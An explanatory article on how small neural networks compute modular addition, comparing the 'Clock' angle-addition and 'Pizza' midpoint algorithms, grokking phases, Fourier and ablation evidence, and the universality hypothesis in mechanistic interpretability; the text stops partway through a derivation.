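# How different neural networks solve modular addition, and what each can be said to grasp

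## What is modular addition, and how can one tell which algorithm a network uses?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. One adds two whole numbers, divides their sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 makes 14, which leaves a remainder of 2, just as six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The only numbers used are 0 to 11, with 0 taking the place of the 12 on a clock face.

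Small neural networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and it has become a standard exercise in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the numbers inside a network to work out how it produces its outputs. The trained networks all give the same answers, but researchers disagree about how they compute them. On one account, a network adds the angles of two points on a circle (the Clock). On another, it averages the two points (the Pizza). In 2025 some researchers argued that these are versions of a single algorithm. The dispute also bears on the philosophical question of whether a network that adds correctly has grasped anything about addition, and if so what.

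### Groups and cosets

The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. Three conditions must hold: the placement of brackets doesn't affect the result, one member (the identity) leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. Modulo 6, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 4, because 2 + 4 = 0 (mod 6). This group is called cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 reaches every member and then returns to the start. The shuffles of a pack of cards also form a group. One shuffle followed by another is a shuffle, and every shuffle has a reverse. The order of two shuffles can affect the result, whereas a + b always equals b + a.

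Within the numbers modulo 6, the pair {0, 3} is a small group of its own, or subgroup, because 3 + 3 = 0. Shifting that pair by 1 gives {1, 4}, and shifting it by 2 gives {2, 5}. These three blocks are the cosets of {0, 3}. They are equal in size, do not overlap, and together contain all six numbers. The even numbers {0, 2, 4} and the odd numbers {1, 3, 5} are the cosets of another subgroup, {0, 2, 4}. Knowing a few cosets that contain a number can be enough to identify it. For example, a number that lies in {1, 4} and is also even must be 4. With a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole set, and most of the networks in this literature work with prime moduli.

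### The networks

A network for this task receives two numbers, a and b, and has to choose one of p possible answers, where p is the modulus. Networks operate on lists of numbers, so each input must be encoded as one. The simplest encoding is the one-hot vector, which for a is a list of p entries with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. It doesn't represent the order of the numbers, such as 8 coming after 7. Many designs then convert this vector into an embedding, a list whose entries training adjusts along with the rest of the network. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings of 128 numbers for a modulus of 113.

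Next comes a layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, sums the results and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with 0. Without that bend the layer could only compute weighted sums. A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into p scores, the logits, one for each possible answer, and the highest logit is the network's prediction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write the whole network in one line:

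f(a, b) = Σₘ ξₘ · σ(⟨hₐ + h_b, θₘ⟩)

Here hₐ and h_b are the codes of the two inputs, θₘ holds the incoming weights of neuron m, σ is the ReLU, and ξₘ holds that neuron's p outgoing weights. This design adds the two codes before the neurons act on them, while other designs concatenate the codes.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, put an attention step before the neurons. Attention carries information between positions in a sequence by giving each position a weighted mixture of what the other positions hold. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sequence is a, b and an equals sign, and the answer comes out at the equals sign, so attention has to bring both numbers there. Because the weights and the contents they mix both depend on the input, attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues,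 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was held constant, which makes it equivalent to a plain ReLU network.

### Grokking

Networks are usually trained on only part of the addition table. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported and named an effect in which a network fits all its training examples but can start to get unseen ones right only much later. The main network of Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but approached full accuracy on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates the difference between memorising answers and learning a rule with a modulus of 5: a lookup table that stores 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 cannot answer 2 + 4, while a rule gives 1. Nanda and colleagues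 found that the general mechanism formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the error on unseen pairs hardly changed, and that weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, then removed the memorised answers. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, report that in each of 20 runs with a modulus of 31, the neurons' responses kept changing and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent during a stretch, fixed in advance, when the training error varied by less than 8 per cent.

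### Numbers on a circle

The embeddings that come out of training are far from arbitrary. In network after network, researchers have found the numbers 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around circles. A circle of frequency k places the number a at the point

(cos 2πka/p, sin 2πka/p)

which is the point at an angle of ka/p of a full turn. With p = 12 and k = 1 this is the ordinary clock face, measured from a different starting point: each step is 30 degrees, so 6 sits at 180 degrees, 8 at 240 and 2 at 60. The frequency says how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start. At k = 5 each step is 150 degrees, and someone walking around the circle would meet the numbers in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same arrangement, so an odd modulus has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, which makes 56 for a modulus of 113.

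If k and p share a factor, several numbers land on the same spot. For example, modulo 6 with k = 2, 0 and 3 coincide, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. These pairs are the cosets described earlier. With a prime modulus, every number lands on a different spot.

A circle suits this task because the angle of a + b equals the angle of a plus the angle of b, up to whole turns, so the wrap-around is automatic. But placing two numbers on a circle does not add them. On the clock face, 8 has the coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 has (−1, 0). The easiest thing for a network to do is sum these coordinates, which gives (−1.5, −0.87). That point is off the circle and far from (0.5, 0.87), the point for the correct answer, 2. The network needs a further step to get from the two positions to the answer, and the Clock and the Pizza are rival proposals about that step. Finding a circular embedding therefore does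 not show which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues found circles both in the network with standard attention and in the one with constant attention.

### The same table by different routes

The function a network computes is its full table of answers, which has 144 entries for a modulus of 12 and 12,769 for a modulus of 113. The algorithm is the procedure that produces those answers. To find 8 + 6 (mod 12), one person might count six hours on from eight, another might work out 14 and subtract 12, and a third might recall the answer from a memorized table. All three would give the same answers in all 144 cases, so their answers alone can't show which method each person used.

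Networks can differ in this hidden way even after the same kind of training. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether the count of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer, by copying in activity from a run on a different input and checking whether the output changed accordingly. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. This shows that perfect accuracy does not determine the internal mechanism, but it does not show that the networks use different algorithms, since the same procedure might be spread over two neurons in one network and three in another.

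### Looking inside

An embedding of 59 numbers in 128 dimensions cannot be plotted directly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the points vary most, and plotting them along the first two makes the circles visible. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tool later in the network, to all the neurons that share a frequency, with one point for every pair (a, b). This reveals the shape the points form, but not whether later layers use it.

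A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Any list can be rewritten this way, so the result is informative when only a few of the waves are large. When Nanda and colleagues transformed the embedding of their network, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The transform can also be applied to the weights of a single neuron. In the networks of He, Wang and colleagues, which used a modulus of 23, the weights of each of the 512 neurons followed a wave of one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies.

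Researchers can test whether a component matters by deleting it, which is called ablation. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five made the network's error much larger. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70 per cent, so the rest had been acting as noise. Zhong and colleagues instead tested how well their constant-attention network did with only some circles of the embedding. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Such experiments are good evidence that a component contributes to the network's answers, but they do not explain why it is there. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that even though waves can represent modular addition, training may not find them.

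The most demanding test is to compare the network's logits with those given by a proposed algorithm's formula, for all the wrong answers as well as the right one. With a modulus of 113, there are about 1.4 million logits to compare. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, a sum of five waves, one for each important frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. That is impressive for a formula with five adjustable numbers, but a good fit is weak evidence until it has been compared with a rival formula's. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their constant-attention network, the Clock's formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance, which might have looked respectable on its own, but the Pizza's formula explained more than 99 per cent. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt about the intermediate steps, because different steps can produce the same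 logits.

### The universality hypothesis

The detailed study of modular addition bears on a larger question, which is whether findings about one network carry over to others. Analysing a network by hand is slow, and it is most useful if they do. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) conjectured that they would: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This conjecture is called the universality hypothesis. A feature here is something that a network represents, such as a curve in an image, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

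*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes between strong and weak universality. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks that train in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that networks share underlying principles, which each implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. The paper's experiments on groups favoured the weak form, because the networks used one family of circuits but learned different members of it from run to run. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), which reviews the wider literature, also found evidence for the weak form and not for the strong.

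Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reach a similar verdict but define the two forms of universality differently. Weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality means that their internal representations converge as well. If one network adds angles and another averages points, and these really are two algorithms, then modular addition counts against even this weak form. Under Chughtai and colleagues' definition, weak universality still holds as long as both algorithms share some common principle.

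Modular addition suits this question unusually well because the correct rule is known, every possible input fits in one table, and the networks are small enough to examine neuron by neuron. Other mathematical groups provide related tasks for comparison. So when Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with only slightly different designs had learned two different algorithms from the same data, the result looked like a counterexample to the universality hypothesis where it should have been easiest to confirm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observe that if networks this small and similar learn different algorithms for the same task, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for one task at once. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) write that the hypothesis had appeared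 untenable by then, and they set out to rescue it.

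## How does a network add by combining angles?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network places the two numbers on a circle, adds their angles, and picks the number at the resulting angle. They called this the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Zhong and colleagues renamed it the Clock, because people do much the same thing when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1.

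### Adding the angles

The Clock first embeds the inputs on a circle, representing a as (cos wa, sin wa) and b as (cos wb, sin wb), where w = 2πk/p.

The second step finds the point at the angle wa + wb. The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it can't simply add the two angles. The angle-addition identities of school trigonometry give the new coordinates in terms of the old ones:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

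sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. These products are the difficult part for a network, because a weighted sum cannot multiply one input by another.

The third step scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between the new point and the position of c:

logit(c) = cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

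If c is the right answer, that angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and the score is 1. With a prime modulus, every other candidate scores less. The formula multiplies by cos wc and sin wc, which don't depend on the inputs, so the last layer can store them as weights and compute the score as a weighted sum.

For 8 + 6 on a clock face, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees, which add up to 420, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. With the coordinates of 8, (−0.5, −0.87), and of 6, (−1, 0), the first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is the position of 2, and the calculation reaches it without subtracting 12. The candidate 2 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

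One can also write each number as a rotation matrix and multiply the two matrices, a form that Chughtai and colleagues extended to other groups. The procedure can also work for modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses discrete logarithms to reduce the task to addition. With a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³. The exponents add to 5, which is 1 (mod 4), so 4 × 3 = 2¹ = 2 (mod 5).

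### Why one circle is not enough

With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. In exact arithmetic, one circle would be enough because the right answer still scores highest, but it leads by only 0.0015. Networks convert logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so odds of 1,000 to 1 between two answers require a difference of 6.9 between their logits. To get that difference from a lead of 0.0015, a network would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500. That takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

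Changing the frequency only changes which numbers nearly coincide. At frequency 14, neighbouring numbers are well apart, but numbers that differ by 8 are 112/113 of a turn apart and so almost coincide. A wrong answer 8 away from the right one therefore scores 0.998. With a prime modulus, some numbers nearly coincide like this at every frequency, because the numbers always occupy the same 113 evenly spaced places, only in a different order.

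The near misses differ from one frequency to another, though, so adding scores from several circles helps. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequencies from their network. At frequency 35, the wrong answer 8 away from the correct one scores −0.990, which almost cancels its 0.998 at frequency 14. With these two frequencies added, the closest competitor is the number 16 away, which scores high on both circles (0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.962 at frequency 35). But it scores −0.65 at frequency 52. The table continues the sum through all five frequencies the network used, weighted equally.

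| Frequencies added | Score of the right answer | Closest wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 8 away | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 16 away | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 48 away | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 52, 41 | 4 | 39 away | 1.10 |
| 14, 35, 52, 41, 42 | 5 | 16 away | 2.41 |

Adding more scores together accounts for some of the lead's growth, but the lead also rises as a share of the top score, from 0.15 per cent to 48 per cent. With all five circles, multiplying the scores by about 2.9 is enough to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. This is constructive interference, in which all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

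### The evidence from one transformer

Nanda and colleagues' main network was a transformer with one attention step of four heads (separate attention computations that run side by side), followed by 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,800 sums, for 40,000 passes, with weight decay set to 1. They measured its performance by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, averaged over many sums. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 possible answers has a loss of 4.73. The finished network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on all the pairs it had not trained on.

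The case for the Clock is easiest to follow backwards from the output. If the account is right, the weights from the neurons to the logits should consist almost entirely of ten waves, cos wc and sin wc at each of the five important frequencies. These ten waves reproduced the weights with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' overall size.

Each of the ten waves picks out one weighted combination of the neurons' outputs, and the Clock predicts that this combination will follow cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b). A single wave of that kind explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in each combination. For frequency 14, one of them came to about

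44.6 cos wa · cos wb − 43.6 sin wa · sin wb

The identity for cos w(a + b) requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign. The network's design doesn't force this, and I think the coefficients' match with the identity is the most convincing detail in the paper.

 This match is hard to explain unless the network really does compute a wave in a + b.

Most individual neurons also had a simple form. For 433 of the 512, sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the layer's waves in a + b at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 77 per cent. In another test, they kept only the ten combinations that the Clock needs, which halved the loss. Deleting those ten and keeping everything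 else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. The network's answers therefore depend on these waves, which are enough to produce them.

Four repeat runs from different random starting weights gave similar results but with other frequencies. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training, and concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised had learned some version of the algorithm. The evidence is stronger for some networks than for others. The Clock's formula explained between 84 and 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of nearly all of them, but only 64 per cent in one that trained on 80 per cent of the pairs and used two frequencies.

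*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control to this kind of test, using a modulus of 31. It ranks the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, keeps or removes the strongest ones, and compares the effect with that of keeping or removing randomly chosen ones. Both networks it compares relied on a small set of the strongest frequencies, though one spread its reliance over more of them.

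### Restricted and excluded loss

After Nanda and colleagues found the important frequencies in the trained network, they checked when during training it had started to use them. They devised two measures for this. Both begin by rewriting the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the loss that remains after deleting everything from the network's output except a constant and the waves in a + b at the important frequencies. It shows how well the general mechanism would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the important frequencies. The idea is that memorised answers follow no regular pattern and so are spread thinly over all frequencies. Deleting the few important ones should therefore hardly affect memorised answers but severely impair the general mechanism.

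The trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. The four repeat runs ended with losses of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the important frequencies lowered the losses to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and deleting those frequencies raised them to between 6.5 and 11.

Over the course of training, the two measures divide the main run into three phases:

- **Memorisation (passes 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network is fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it will later use.
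- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and the loss on unseen pairs both stay flat, but excluded loss rises, so the answers to the training pairs increasingly depend on the important frequencies. Restricted loss begins to fall, and so does the sum of the squared weights.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** Excluded loss levels off and restricted loss keeps falling. The squared weights drop sharply, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly falls with them.

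On this account, leftover memorised answers overwhelm the general mechanism's output on unseen pairs until the cleanup removes them. The measures depend on hindsight because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the change will come.

Their other experiments support the role they give to weight decay. Their networks did not grok without it or a similar pressure. Some grokked with dropout instead, which switches off neurons at random during training. With a modulus of 53, which leaves far fewer sums to memorise, a weight decay setting of 1 was too weak, but 5 worked. The gap between memorising and generalising disappeared when they trained on 60 per cent of the pairs or more.

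He and colleagues also found three stages, though divided differently, in networks without attention that trained on 75 per cent of the pairs. Memorisation is followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first, the strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and the loss on unseen pairs falls sharply. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent. The weights were still growing overall in the first of these two stages, whereas those in Nanda and colleagues' network were already shrinking during circuit formation. The networks differed in design and in how much data they trained on, so it is not clear that one timetable should fit both.

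### Where the multiplication happens

The Clock needs products such as cos wa · cos wb, and a transformer can compute them in two places. Zhong and colleagues emphasize attention, which can multiply because its weights depend on a and b.

Nanda and colleagues measured those weights. In each head, the weight on a followed a wave of one frequency in a minus the same wave in b, around an average of one half, and this form explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance. For the head at frequency 52, the weight on a was close to ½ + 0.29(cos wa − cos wb), leaving out a small sine term, and b received nearly all the rest. If the head applies these weights to the sine coordinates of the two numbers, the result is

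½(sin wa + sin wb) + 0.29(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb)

Multiplying out the brackets gives −0.29 sin w(a + b), along with terms that involve only a or only b. The head has therefore produced a wave in a + b, as the second step of the Clock requires.

But only two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two shared frequency 42. Their variations had opposite signs and their contents were nearly identical, so their products cancelled and left a stronger copy of the original waves. By elimination, most of the multiplication at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must happen in the ReLU layer. Deleting the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, but this doesn't show how much of the multiplication they do, because they also bring a and b to the position where the network outputs the answer.

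It is less obvious how a ReLU layer could multiply. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and |x|, like x², is even, meaning that it has the same value for x and −x. Squaring a sum produces a product: (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². Since |x| behaves roughly like x², a neuron that applies ReLU to cos wa + cos wb will produce some cos wa · cos wb.

He and colleagues tested how much the even part matters by swapping the activation function after training. Their network still got every sum right when |x| or x² replaced the ReLU. With x or x³, which have no even part, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing with their modulus of 23. This shows how a ReLU layer can supply the products in a network without attention, but it is not direct evidence about Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

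Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Nanda and colleagues described what goes into that transformer's ReLU layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Nanda and colleagues measured the circular embeddings, the attention weights, the output weights and the waves in a + b. They inferred from the layer's inputs and outputs that the network uses the Clock's identities to get from the circles to those waves.

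The ablations leave some room for another explanation. They show that waves in a + b are enough to give the right answers, but the network also produced other terms, and its loss fell when Nanda and colleagues deleted them. They interpreted these terms as noise, but a different algorithm might also produce them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later concluded, partly from trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, that the Clock does not arise in practice.

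## How does a network add by averaging two points?

A transformer with constant attention weights a and b the same way whatever their values, so it cannot use attention to multiply their coordinates. Its ReLU neurons receive essentially the sum of the two embeddings. Zhong and colleagues trained such a network until it got every sum right, and found that its logits did not match those expected from the Clock. They proposed that the network instead uses the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. They called this method the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle, where a pizza's toppings go, and divides it into slices.

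### From the midpoint to the answer

The Pizza starts with the same circular embedding as the Clock but averages the two points. For 8 + 6 on a clock face, the midpoint of (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.433), which lies 0.866 from the centre at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, the same total the Clock gets by adding the two angles, so the answer is 2.

Doubling works because the midpoint lies on the line that halves the angle between the two numbers. With 8 at 240 degrees and 6 at 180, that line is at 210 degrees, half the sum of their angles. Sometimes the midpoint lies in the opposite direction from half the sum. The numbers 1 and 11 are at 30 and 330 degrees, so half the sum is 180, but their midpoint is at 0 degrees. The answer is still correct because doubling turns the 180-degree difference into a full turn. Both directions therefore give 0,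 which is 1 + 11 (mod 12).

Two trigonometric identities give the general rule:

(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

On the right, cos(w(a + b)/2) and sin(w(a + b)/2) are the coordinates of the point at half the summed angle. The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears in both lines and sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre. When the factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from the point at half the summed angle. For 8 and 6, which are 60 degrees apart, the factor is cos 30°, or 0.866.

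All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On the clock face, 1 + 1, 3 + 11, 5 + 9 and 8 + 6 all equal 2, and their midpoints lie at 30 or 210 degrees. The points nearer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the pizza. There are 24 slices for the twelve answers, and 2p slices for a modulus of p.

The doubling step has to produce a vector that points towards the answer and is as long as the midpoint's distance from the centre:

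|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))

The bars stand for the absolute value, which drops a minus sign. They ensure that a midpoint on the opposite side gives the same result. The last layer then works as in the Clock, and gives each candidate c the score

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

This is the Clock's formula multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 6, the extra factor lowers the score of 2 from 1 to 0.87 and the scores of its neighbours from 0.87 to 0.75. Both formulas rank the candidates in the same order, but with the Pizza, the right answer's lead shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. A network could in principle skip the doubling and compare the midpoint directly with each answer's line. Zhong and colleagues write that this is not common in trained networks, and it would produce a different pattern of logits.

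### Doubling an angle with ReLUs

The network holds the midpoint as a pair of coordinates, so it cannot simply multiply an angle by two. But ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and absolute values can double an angle approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 and −1 at 90, and they never differ by more than 0.17. The approximation works because taking the absolute value gives opposite points the same value, which turns a wave that repeats once per turn into one that repeats twice.

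Zhong and colleagues give an example that uses four absolute values to turn a midpoint (x, y) into a new point. The first new coordinate is |x| − |y|. The second is (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, the same calculation turned by 45 degrees. For the midpoint of 8 and 6, the new point is (0.317, 0.612), at an angle of about 63 degrees. This is close enough to 60 degrees, the angle for 2, that 2 scores highest.

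Trained networks use more elaborate versions of this. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one network that had two ReLU layers and no attention. The second ReLU had almost no function, since removing it left accuracy at 100 per cent and slightly lowered the loss. Most neurons in the first layer served a single circle, so the circles hardly interfered with one another. For one circle, they found 44 neurons that responded to midpoints in different directions. As the direction t moved around the circle, a weighted sum of these neurons' outputs closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), a scaled and shifted wave in the doubled angle. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the weights and not only from the network's answers.

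### Opposite points

The Pizza fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are different (8 and 10). The centre has no direction to double, and the formula gives every candidate a score of 0. The Clock can add the angles of opposite points as easily as any others.

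With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Modulo 59, the most nearly opposite numbers are 29/59 of a turn apart, and their midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre. Every score for such a pair is multiplied by 0.027, so small errors elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

Using several circles helps because numbers nearly opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, which they call Model A, had three main circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table shows how far the midpoint is from the centre of each circle, for the pairs that are most nearly opposite on one of them.

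| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Each of these pairs is almost useless on one circle, but at least one other circle still gives it a clear direction.

### The evidence from Model A

Model A was a one-layer transformer that trained on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues compared it with Model B, which had ordinary attention and which they took to be using the Clock. (The opening of their paper's fourth section accidentally swaps the two labels.)

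The Pizza's formula predicts that the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. In Model A, this logit was roughly the same for all pairs with the same difference but varied clearly across differences. Model B showed no such dependence. Zhong and colleagues later based one of their measures for sorting networks on this contrast.

The pattern is easier to see on one circle at a time. Zhong and colleagues kept only two of the embedding's principal components, which together form one circle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call this circle isolation. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With the first three circles, Model B got every sum right and Model A got 91.4 per cent right. Model A's failures are strong evidence for the Pizza,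 because they occur where that method's formula predicts them and the Clock gives no reason to expect them.

On each of Model A's main circles, the Pizza's formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock's explained about 75 per cent. The Clock's 75 per cent doesn't suggest that Model A partly uses the Clock, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that depends on a − b. Even if a network followed the Pizza's formula exactly, the Clock's would still explain about four-fifths of the variance.

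### Accompanying pizzas

Model A's embedding also contained three further circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main ones. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two numbers half a turn apart on the main circle land on the same point of the accompanying one. On a clock face with frequency 2, 1 and 7 are both at 60 degrees, and 2 and 8 are both at 120. The midpoints of these two pairs are now at different points on the rim.

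The midpoint on the accompanying circle is

cos w(a − b) · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))

where w still belongs to the main circle. This already contains the full summed angle, so the network doesn't need to double anything. It scores the candidates with the sign reversed:

logit(c) = −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c)

For opposite numbers, cos w(a − b) is −1, so the two minus signs cancel and the right answer scores 1. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is at 60 degrees, and the right answer, 8, is directly opposite, at 240 degrees on the main circle.

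When the two numbers are close together, this term lowers the right answer's score, but the main circle's score is high for those pairs. If the accompanying term has 0.3 times the weight of the main one, the factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) ranges from 0.30 to 0.72 instead of from 0 to 1. With the second circle, the network's confidence therefore varies less from pair to pair.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated the accompanying circles, this formula explained more than 97 per cent of the variance in the logits. But these circles contributed little to the finished network's accuracy. On their own they gave 16.7 per cent, and removing them lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. The 99.7 per cent is higher than the 91.4 per cent from circle isolation, perhaps because isolation also deleted smaller parts of the embedding. Removing a similar circle from a constant-attention network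 600 passes into its training lowered accuracy more, from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying circles form early to compensate for opposite pairs, and that weight decay later prunes them. The comparison between the two networks fits this conjecture but is too small to establish it.

### Multiplication by squaring

A ReLU yields the products that the Clock needs only approximately, whereas squaring yields them exactly. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a full set of weights for a network whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. A neuron of frequency k receives

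cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are offsets, fixed for each neuron, that shift its two waves. Squaring this sum produces the cross term

2 cos(wa + φ₁) · cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

The neuron's output therefore contains the wave in a + b that the task requires. It also contains unwanted waves in a − b, 2a and 2b, and a constant.

The output weights separate the useful wave from the others. In Gromov's construction, each neuron's output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The offsets then cancel in one term, cos w(a + b − c), which is the same for all neurons of a given frequency. Every other term keeps an offset that varies randomly between neurons, so these terms largely cancel when summed over many neurons. Summed over all frequencies, the remaining waves produce a peak at the right answer and almost nothing elsewhere.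 He et al. describe such a scheme as a majority vote, in which each neuron's contribution is biased but the biases cancel across neurons with varied frequencies and offsets.

Gromov found that trained networks came close to this solution. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. They also reached full accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs with random offsets, presumably because training adjusts the offsets to cancel better. The networks grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, unlike those of Nanda and colleagues. Yip and colleagues object that Gromov gave too little evidence that the trained networks follow the formula, because other algorithms could also use single-frequency weights. The clustering partly answers this objection because it is a more specific prediction of the formula, but it does not test the whole calculation.

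Gromov's scores contain no factor that depends on a − b, so opposite points cause no trouble. The reason is that a and b have independent offsets. In Zhong and colleagues' main transformers, one embedding serves both numbers, which makes φ₁ and φ₂ equal. If one imposes that condition on Gromov's network, the waves in 2a and 2b no longer cancel, and the scores become proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c)

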